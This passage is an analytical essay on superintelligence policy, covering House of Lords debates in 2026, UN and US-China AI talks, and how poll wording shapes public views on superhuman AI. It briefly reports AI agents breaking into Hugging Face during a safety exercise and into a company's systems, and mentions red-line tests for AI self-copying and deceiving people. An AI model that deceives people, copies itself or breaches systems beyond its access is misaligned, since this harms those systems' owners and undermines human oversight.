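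A race could also bring about a superintelligence that would otherwise never have arrived. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster if it arrives, and a race raises the probability of its arrival from 10 to 11 percent without making development less careful. The race would then add 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of disaster. The debate would remove only 0.01 percentage points, because it helps only if superintelligence arrives. The debate would again do more harm than good if its chance of setting off a race exceeded about 10 percent.

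Nobody has measured *r*, *q* or *s*, and the form of the debate would affect all three. A session on how to win the race to AGI would probably raise *q*. A session on shared limits and early warning might lower it, especially if speakers admitted how uncertain the forecasts are. Fisher and Severini expect that admission to help governments influence what happens, because leaders who doubt that AGI is inevitable have less reason to rush towards it.

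## What happened when parliaments and the United Nations debated superintelligence

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, discussed superintelligence four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. These discussions are a useful test of the case for high-level debate because members, called peers, made specific requests and ministers had to answer on the record. Two were oral questions, in which several peers question a minister for a few minutes. The other two were questions for short debate, in which peers make brief speeches and a minister responds. Neither procedure ends in a vote, so a minister can respond without agreeing to anything. Here, a commitment means a new government promise that others could later check.

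The requests and answers below come from Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record.

| Occasion | Opened by | Main request | Minister's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January, short debate | Lord Fairfax of Cameron (Conservative) | Recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban | Existing regulators, model testing and research funding |
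| 26 January, oral question | Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (Labour) | Regulate the development of superintelligence and talk to other countries about safety controls | Most AI needs regulation where people use it, and the UK already works with other countries |
| 29 January, short debate | Lord Hunt | Propose an international moratorium | No commitment to a moratorium or to new legislation |
| 3 February, oral question | Baroness Berger (Labour) | Say when superintelligence will arrive and what it will do to the UK | Some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 |

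### For and against a moratorium

Fairfax began with a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He thought the government had perhaps five years to act, and Baroness Cass feared it had less.

In the 29 January debate recorded in Hansard, Hunt made the fuller case for an agreement among states. He said that companies had made superintelligence their explicit goal and that each felt compelled to hurry because its competitors were. Bostrom and his co-authors had wanted common rules for the same reason. Hunt added that no country, including the United States and China, would gain from losing control of its infrastructure or military systems. That shared interest doesn't guarantee an agreement, since a government may believe it can keep control where others would fail.

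Ten peers besides the minister spoke that day, and five of them supported a moratorium or a prohibition. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that expert estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe ran from 5 to 20 percent, and that nobody in aviation or nuclear power would accept even 1 percent. The Bishop of Hereford worried about intelligence without wisdom or love, and wanted a moratorium until developers could build machines that had such virtues and could be shut down safely. His condition would be much harder to meet than the scientific and public consensus called for in the public statement that Baroness Foster cited.

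Four others opposed a moratorium or thought it would fail. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had talked to colleagues at two British research bodies and concluded that nobody could enforce one. Lord Patel also thought it unenforceable and did not want to delay work on proteins, energy and climate change. Lord Stevenson objected to suppressing discovery at all. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president. In the meantime, she wanted researchers to tell the government about their progress, and companies to report on their AI and submit to audits.

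Lord Markham, a Conservative, gave the most detailed argument about enforcement. He said North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible facilities. He thought superintelligent AI would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would restrict Western countries while hostile states or terrorists kept developing it. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so this objection applies only if some developers stay outside the agreement or cheat.

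Whether they could cheat on a moratorium depends on how much hardware superintelligence needs. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had pointed out that the most advanced systems depend on chips from a scarce supply of specialised machines, and companies install those chips in enormous data centres. If he is right, inspectors could look for this hardware. If later methods reach the same capabilities with less of it, Markham's worry becomes more serious. Neither peer estimated how much hardware superintelligence would need.

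Supporters also cited treaties that states had concluded in difficult times. Hunt named the Chemical Weapons Convention and a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the one in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. If so, the example is weaker than he suggested, because that treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2019. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009.

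The Montreal Protocol still shows that rivals can agree to phase out something profitable. But industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals, while a government that gives up superintelligence would lose any benefits that only superintelligence could provide. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Hunt took this as a sign of momentum. It illustrates the obstacle to a pause at least as well, since every participant can make the same offer and keep building.

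### Whether the Warnock committee is a good precedent

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, wanted something less demanding than a ban. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on the ethics of human fertilisation and embryology. The committee's 1984 report proposed that researchers not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. At the time, researchers could keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days. The limit has lasted 40 years, although people are now debating it again.

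Harding said on 8 January that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, studies what the models do but not what they *should* do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to settle that question, as Warnock's committee had settled earlier ethical questions. Hunt added that the committee had helped set a global standard and that its framework had given British researchers a competitive advantage.

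The timing is less comparable than Harding suggested. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, so Warnock's committee could consider a working technology as well as a future one, while a committee on superintelligence would have only weaker systems to study. Parliament did not put the 14-day limit into law until 1990, eight years after the committee began. If a British committee started in 2026 and the process took as long, its rule would become law in 2034, four years after the date that ministers attributed to some experts.

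The 14-day rule was easy to apply, but no comparable line marks the arrival of superintelligence. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, complained on 8 January that governments, companies and researchers couldn't agree on what AGI means, and thought regulation would lag behind until they did. Tarassenko preferred a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, roughly an unskilled person, to level 5, which outperforms everyone. He placed general AI at level 1, but said that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had already reached level 5 in its narrow field. A ban on "superhuman AI" could therefore cover harmless scientific tools unless it was carefully worded.

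A committee might avoid this problem by choosing a warning sign that researchers can test for. Lord Leong, a government minister, told peers on 3 February that the AI Security Institute already tests models against red lines that include copying themselves without help and deceiving people. A limit on self-copying would be closer to the 14-day rule than a limit on superintelligence would be, because testers could observe a breach. They would still have to decide how reliably a system must be able to copy itself to breach the limit.

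The largest difference is in whom British law can bind. It could bind British clinics and laboratories, but Leong acknowledged on 8 January that American companies are the main providers of the most capable models, so a British rule would apply to few of the developers that matter unless other countries copied it. The 14-day limit also did not restrict researchers at first, since they could not yet keep embryos alive that long, whereas AI companies have said publicly that they are trying to build superintelligence.

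Warnock's committee is therefore a better model for how to hold the discussion than for what rule to adopt. It is still useful, because peers who disagreed about a ban could agree on an inquiry. Tarassenko, for example, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable but also wanted a commission. Clement-Jones recalled that the Lords' own committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, without success.

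### The government's answers

Harding made her request directly on 26 January, saying that the AI Security Institute's work was too narrow for the purpose. According to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister for business and technology, replied that the institute looks at "the science and the implications of AI" and works with other research institutes. When Tarassenko asked again on 3 February for a commission or working group of experts, Leong described the institute's tests. The expense and difficulty of a moratorium cannot explain this refusal, because an inquiry would have been cheap and would not have committed the government to any particular policy.

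The government mainly argued that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, with the medicines regulator handling AI in healthcare and the data-protection regulator handling AI that uses personal data. Clement-Jones argued that this approach would fail with superintelligence, because nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. On 8 January he asked Leong whether it gave developers of general AI a free pass. Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally doubted that a single bill could cover everything.

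Clement-Jones raised a promise that Labour, the governing party, had made to voters in 2024 to introduce "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months later, it had published neither a draft law nor a consultation. Lloyd said on 26 January that ministers do not speculate about future legislation, and she gave much the same answer three days later in Hunt's debate. She said the government was prepared to take further action, but did not say what or when.

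Her speech on 29 January ended with the closest thing to a reasoned reply to Hunt. She said that the UK's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI was the way to "keep us safest of all", since resilience depends on being competitive. Hunt had argued that competition was the danger, and she did not explain why he was wrong. Both may be right, because one country can make itself safer by keeping up while countries as a whole become less safe.

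Ministers mentioned up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable, in addition to the institute's own work, and about £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. These sums show where the government had put its effort, but it had planned both before the debates, so they are not evidence that discussing superintelligence made it compete harder to develop AI.

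Ministers also changed how they described the timetable. On 8 January Leong said that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030. On 26 January Lloyd told peers that there was "ongoing debate" about whether superintelligence was achievable at all. On 3 February, according to Hansard, Leong answered Berger's question about superintelligence by saying that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger then thanked him as if he had said that experts expected superintelligent AI within "the next couple of years", which was both more certain and sooner than his actual answer. Fisher and Severini had criticised the UN Secretary-General for a similar slip.

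In the same session, another peer, the Conservative Lord Ranger, gave a different estimate. He equated AGI with "the singularity" and said that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if at all. He then asked how small AI companies could win more government contracts. Leong answered the question about contracts but didn't address the dates, and nobody tried to reconcile the two estimates, which were about a decade apart.

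The debates offer a little evidence on whether superintelligence distracts politicians from present harms. On 8 January Baroness Kidron talked about British dependence on American software companies, and Baroness Foster about unregulated talking toys and young people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. Baroness Bennett, who was sceptical about AGI, spoke mostly about power cuts and the resilience of networks. Leong's most concrete remarks about regulation concerned chatbots, whose risks the Technology Secretary had promised to examine further. These peers came to debate superintelligence and then discussed whatever worried them most. The debate took 52 minutes, so it can't have displaced much other business.

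Over the four sessions, ministers promised to write to peers whose questions they had not answered and to keep the House informed about any proposals. They put a forecast of 2030 on the record without endorsing it. They did not agree to a moratorium, a ban within the UK, an ethics commission or a date for legislation.

### ControlAI's part in the debates

Several of the peers had support from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It helped Fairfax prepare his speech, and he thanked it at the start. On 29 January, Hunt and Foster thanked it for its support. Baroness Ritchie credited its advisers for their briefings. Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties backed its British campaign. Besides the ban, the campaign calls for licences for advanced AI and for developers to demonstrate safety before deployment.

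Some of the speeches overlap in ways that suggest shared briefing material. On 8 January Goldsmith warned against "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and on 29 January Foster warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes". Goldsmith and Clement-Jones both quoted a remark by the head of Anthropic, an AI company, that people understand perhaps 3 percent of how AI systems work. Cass told the House she could skip some of her quotations because earlier speakers had used them.

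Legislators often rely on outside groups for research, and these peers declared the help openly. Members with links to industry also spoke, including Ranger, who declared that he had co-founded an alliance of AI businesses. But one organisation assisted several of the peers who raised concerns, so their number is weaker evidence of spreading concern than it appears. This assistance also suggests that a campaign with a clear demand and a few willing members can get a subject onto the agenda quickly, but can't make a minister agree to the demand.

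### The United Nations

In 2025, the experts convened by former General Assembly presidents asked the Assembly to hold a session devoted to AGI. When Lloyd told the Lords about the UN's work on AI in January 2026, she named two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly had set up both in August 2025 to deal with non-military AI. The panel assesses scientific evidence, and the dialogue, whose July 2026 venue is Geneva, lets governments and others exchange views.

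These bodies could meet part of the experts' request. The panel might do some of the work of the proposed observatory if the panel's members chose to track progress towards AGI. But neither body can bind a state, and neither provides an equivalent to the convention with red lines that the experts proposed.

Speeches at the UN produced little that anyone could check. Lloyd reminded peers that the Deputy Prime Minister had told the Security Council the previous autumn that the UK would use AI "responsibly, safely, legally and ethically". No one could hold the government to that pledge without knowing what it would count as irresponsible. More than 300 public figures had also launched a call at the General Assembly for international red lines. Clement-Jones had joined the call, but only governments could make such an agreement.

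The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the UN, had already drawn up a legally binding framework convention on AI. Lloyd praised it on 29 January as the first international agreement on the subject. Five days later, Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify it. Leong spoke about British leadership in international forums but gave no date.

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for any global agreement, disagree about the UN's role. In September 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether talks between the two countries would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel". Trump took nearly the opposite view. *US, China leaders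 agree on human control of military SI*, published by the US government's international broadcaster VOA, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. China risks little by supporting the UN while the United States blocks strong rules there, so Guo's statement does not show what China would accept in a treaty.

### The United States and China

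Talks between China and the United States went further, though the name later given to them is misleading. China confirmed in May 2026 that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Officials held the first round in September during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington soon afterwards, and the White House then announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

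American officials under Trump use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any kind. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that both presidents had agreed to the term. Two days after the announcement, however, Guo spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", and Chinese news outlets continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference matters when counting high-level debates about superintelligence, because two presidents who discuss "SI" may be talking about hacking tools or battlefield software that already exists. Their agreement to discuss SI does not mean that either accepts Bostrom's concept or fears an intelligence explosion.

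The September meetings did produce one specific undertaking. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* explained what it would need in order to work:

- Each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents.
- The two sides must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other.
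- Technical staff have to run the channel and protect sensitive information.

One of those experts, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining access to websites in the other country without permission. Earlier in the year, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A similar accident in a Chinese hospital or power station could look like an American attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel would not slow AI development or limit what companies build.

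Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. China was close enough behind in AI to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in the AI talks, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation", which leaves the scope unclear. The first phrase might cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might cover only the order to start an attack.

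VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Bessent's account alongside Xinhua's even vaguer one, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. An officer who approves every recommendation a machine makes would satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, feared that commanders under pressure would do much the same unless the two sides defined which decisions must stay with people.

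The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The broader principle may give negotiators a starting point, but until somebody writes it down, it remains a statement of intent that each side can describe differently.

Rivalry continued throughout. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of the talks included promises of closer cooperation on AI. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over chips or minerals could also interrupt work on the incident channel, which both countries would need most when relations were bad.

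Bessent had said on 10 November that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date for the next round. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared testing methods would help, since neither country could judge whether the other's developers had met a standard without some agreement on how to measure it.

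## What surveys find about superhuman AI, and how far the wording decides it

The peers who debated superintelligence had briefings from campaigners, but people who answer polls about it usually get a sentence or two from the pollster, and many have never thought about the subject. Public First, a polling firm, found that 44 percent of Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence, and that 23 percent thought the attempt was a good idea. Some respondents probably formed their view of the attempt moments after learning of it.

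### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse found this problem in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business, so many people switched sides and back again that their answers looked random. Converse inferred that a minority had a settled view and most of the others had made up an answer on the spot, which he called a non-attitude. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area around 1980 about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third took a position on it.

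People whom Annenberg surveyed twice gave fairly stable answers about AI in general, so those opinions don't seem to be random. The same may not be true of opinions about superintelligence, because people have some experience of AI but none of superintelligence.

Answers to more remote questions look much less reliable. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a research group's overview of about 28 surveys, gives two examples. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent in one survey and 15 percent in another. In three other surveys, 6, 10 and 22 percent of respondents said AI was already smarter than people. Some of the 22 percent may have thought the question was about AI in the abstract.

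Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out. In an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, a majority of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are, while a majority of a similar group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Pollsters can reduce this bias by making respondents choose between two positions, but then the result depends on which positions they offer.

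Pollsters can define an unfamiliar term so that everyone answers about the same thing, but the definition can push people towards an answer. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question, and 48 percent expected more good than harm. Its researchers were unsure why the results differed so much. Their survey offered a finer scale of answers, which would draw some people away from the middle, and they suspected that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines.

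Several sponsors also have a policy agenda. In a 2023 press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, the AI Policy Institute said it would "both gauge and shape public opinion" and use the results to press lawmakers to act. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, leans toward faster development. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that would let the country develop AI as quickly as possible, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support rose to 33 percent, which the group called a "14% increase", probably meaning 14 percentage points. Either sponsor can get a helpful number without falsifying anything, by choosing what people think about just before they answer.

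In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed this literature for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They concluded that results depend heavily on question wording, sampling and timing. They drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions, most of which asked what people believed about AI. Those beliefs can be quite different from what people feel about AI or would do about it. For example, a voter may agree that superintelligence is dangerous but not consider it when voting.

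### What Americans expect and want

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", then answered questions about both benefits and risks. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

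Respondents may not have had those dates in mind before the survey, whether or not the dates are right. In 2023, AI Impacts noticed that Americans expected human-level AI in about five years, yet most did not expect it to take their own jobs soon. When they answered in their own words, they also did not seem to expect AI to transform society soon. People who answer "within five years" may mean little more than "fairly soon".

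About two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The institute counted an estimate of 61 percent or more as likely. This figure is hard to use because respondents were asked to assume that proper safeguards were missing. Around half expected development to be quick and the safeguards minimal, but the published summary does not combine the two answers into an estimate of how much harm people actually expected.

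Sixty-four percent of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". The 64 percent includes both people who may look forward to superintelligence once it is proven safe and people who reject it whatever the proof. For expert-level AI, the institute published the two shares separately. Forty percent wanted to wait for proof and 17 percent said never, so fewer than a third of those who opposed building it under present conditions wanted a permanent ban.

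Some respondents also supported policies that don't fit together easily. Sixty-four percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37 percent supported both. Many of them were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than for a particular policy, though they could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards.

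The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a survey of 1,007 likely voters, whom the institute recruited from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Three of the items were statements for people to agree or disagree with:

| Statement, in brief | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
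| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure that somebody deals with it | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |

Respondents could agree with these statements without giving anything up, and agreement bias would raise all three figures. The statement about Congress also contains two claims, so no single answer fits a voter who thinks the risk is exaggerated but likes congressional oversight. If the institute had also asked whether companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI as long as they take reasonable precautions, some of the 82 percent might have agreed with that too.

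The idea of an off switch is also ambiguous. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, explains that researchers use it for several kinds of control, including governments restricting access to the specialised chips that AI needs, developers cutting off access to a running model, and somebody disconnecting a data centre's power. The question mentioned none of these, so the 86 percent could include both voters who imagined pulling a plug and voters who imagined international licences for computer chips.

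Three months later, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted AI stopped completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. Most thought the United States had to develop AI to stay competitive, and had to do it faster than China. Most also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. CBS does not campaign for or against AI, so its poll is a useful check on the other two.

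### How 63 percent can favour preventing superintelligence while few want AI stopped

In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute. Vox reported that 63 percent of them wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In 2026 CBS found that hardly anyone wanted to stop AI. The two pollsters asked about different things, so their results could both be correct even if opinion didn't change between the surveys.

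The 2023 question may not have been about prevention. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* quotes it as asking whether regulation should have "the goal of delaying super intelligence", and reports that 63 percent agreed, 16 percent disagreed and 21 percent didn't know. Delaying is much closer to slowing down than to preventing, so if respondents saw the word "delaying", much of the contradiction disappears.

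The table sets this question beside others on the same theme.

| Survey | What people would limit | How they would limit it | Alternative on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 poll in Vox | Superintelligence | Regulation to delay or prevent it | Disagreeing | 63% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI | Wait for proof of safety, or never build it | Building it sooner | 64% for |
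| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Systems more powerful than today's | Temporary ban until research shows they are safe | No regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Systems more powerful than today's | The same temporary ban | Compulsory safety measures | 21% for the ban, 66% for safety measures |
| CBS News, September 2026 | AI as a whole | Stop it completely | Slowing down | Very few for stopping |

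The two questions from June 2026 are the most informative, because the same people answered both and essentially only the alternative to the ban changed. Support for the ban fell from 63 to 21 percent, so at least 42 percent of voters must have chosen it over no regulation but not over compulsory safety measures. The institute found the same pattern with data centres. When the alternative was to accept them without rules for AI, 57 percent preferred a local ban, but only 38 percent did when the alternative included rules.

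The option that defeated the ban would require companies to build in "guardrails" that prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. Voters who accepted that description had little reason to want a ban, but one of the main disputes is over whether anybody can build such guardrails for a superintelligence. A fairer test might have added that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work, though this would have pushed some people back towards the ban.

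Changing the technology named in a survey question seems to affect responses less than changing the alternatives offered, at least when the technologies are similar. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 percent wanted to wait for proof or never build superhuman AI, compared with 57 percent for expert-level AI, apparently on the same scale of answers. That 7-point difference is small compared with the 42-point difference from changing the alternatives. However, "AI altogether" is a much broader category than expert-level AI. It includes translation software and programs that read medical scans, which many people would not give up even if they would give up a hypothetical machine.

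One person could therefore want hospitals to use AI, companies to release new models more slowly, and no one to build a superintelligence. Without changing her opinion, she would have been among the 63 percent in 2023 and would have told CBS in 2026 that AI should be slowed down.

Support for a pause also varies between versions of the question. In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, YouGov asked about one several times. In two of the versions that AI Impacts lists, 56 and 58 percent supported the pause, and about a quarter of respondents or slightly fewer took neither side. In a third, 80 percent supported it and 19 percent opposed it. The most likely explanation is that the third version had no undecided option, so most people who would have chosen that option supported the pause instead.

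Rethink Priorities asked about the same letter in more neutral terms. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, and it briefly described the opposing view. Fifty-one percent supported the pause, 25 percent opposed it and 20 percent were neutral. Including the opposing view probably does not explain the whole difference from YouGov's results, since 60 percent still supported the pause in a YouGov version that included a short statement against it.

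Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, drew a similar conclusion from his own polling. He told TIME that people did not see stopping AI as an option but thought it risky to give the industry free rein, and that they overwhelmingly wanted a third path with guardrails. The institute deserves credit for publishing a result in which a ban does badly, but it advocates guardrails itself, so its finding that voters prefer them to a ban does not go against its interests. The CBS result is better evidence that few Americans want to stop AI.

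### Prompted worry and ranked worry

Answers about danger depend just as much on which other risks the question lists. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, 18 percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities then asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. An estimated 4 percent picked AI and 42 percent nuclear war. AI came last among the specific causes, behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

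Both results can be true of the same public. A ranking shows which danger people put first, but not how likely they think the others are. Someone who gave nuclear war a 12 percent chance of ending humanity and AI a 10 percent chance would pick nuclear war but still have good reason to be frightened of AI. The 4 percent therefore understates concern about AI. The figure of nearly half probably overstates it, since the question itself mentions the end of the human race before people say whether it concerns them.

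Rethink Priorities tried to find out what lay between. It asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all. It also put time limits on the question about extinction:

| Question | Share who thought it likely |
|---|---|
| YouGov, no time limit | 44% "very" or "somewhat" likely |
| Rethink Priorities, within 50 years | 22% "moderately likely" or more |
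| Rethink Priorities, within 10 years | 9% "moderately likely" or more |

The questions differ in their scale labels as well as in whether they set a time limit. But a question without a time limit lets respondents count the very distant future, and a reader of the headline may assume the respondents meant their own lifetimes.

People might also hide their real view for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent, twice the 9 percent who actually said so. Some people may have believed it but not admitted it, or respondents may just have overestimated how worried others were. The researchers could not tell which.

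This ranking is now more than three years old, and AI agents have since broken into a real company's systems. More recent polls have usually asked about AI by itself, which doesn't show where people would place it among other dangers. The nearest thing to a newer ranking is in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which compares goals within AI policy. Eight in ten American adults think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, about as many say the same about protecting workers, and around half about promoting innovation. Losing control of AI could still rank well below nuclear war or the price of food on a list that wasn't limited to AI.

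### Outside the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems with a different kind of survey. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. These features were combined at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Agreement bias has little effect because people must pick one proposal over another. Participants also read about benefits and risks before choosing.

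Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, or roughly 56 percent against 44. The preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as strong. These margins are not directly comparable with the 82 and 86 percent in the American polls, because respondents also weighed each proposal's other features. But their modest size suggests that people care more about innovation than their answers to a bare statement about control would show.

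The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in Brazil and South Africa. It was modest in India, and in China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. Respondents in China preferred national rules, those in the United States had no clear preference, and those in the other five countries preferred international rules. This weakens the hope that public opinion will push governments towards a global agreement on superintelligence, because interest seems lowest in the United States and China, the two countries such an agreement would need most.

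The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and did not mention superintelligence. The responses can therefore show how people weigh safety against innovation in general, but not whether people in Beijing or Delhi would want to ban a machine smarter than themselves.

Surveys also find much more optimism about AI in Asia than in Europe and North America. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. More than 80 percent of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. In Singapore, 81 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76 percent in Indonesia. Trust was lower in South Korea, at 46 percent, and in Japan, at 32 percent, about the same as the 31 percent in the United States.

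Someone who trusts the government to control a technology can be optimistic about it and still want strict rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, general agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, although the Chinese are among the most enthusiastic about AI and the British and Americans are among the least. The survey question did not specify the purpose of regulation, so British respondents could have taken it to mean restraint, while Chinese respondents could have taken it to mean orderly progress.

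Another survey in the Stanford HAI collection, by Ipsos and Google, seems to contradict Lundgren and Tallberg's. Across 21 countries, 58 percent of respondents said it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41 percent preferred to protect industries through regulation. The wording explains most of the difference. Ipsos and Google asked about innovation that advances medicine and regulation that protects industries, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation that protects public safety. The countries also rank differently. Indian respondents had only a modest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, but 54 percent of them chose regulation in the Ipsos and Google survey, the highest share of any country. Indians may worry more about jobs and local businesses than about dangerous machines, in which case whether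 they look cautious or bold would depend on the question.

Wording may also affect measures of trust. The same collection includes a Pew survey from spring 2025 in which 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 13 points more than trusted it to do so "responsibly" in the Ipsos survey. The two surveys used different samples, so the adverb may not explain the gap, but someone may well think officials are capable of regulating AI and still doubt their motives.

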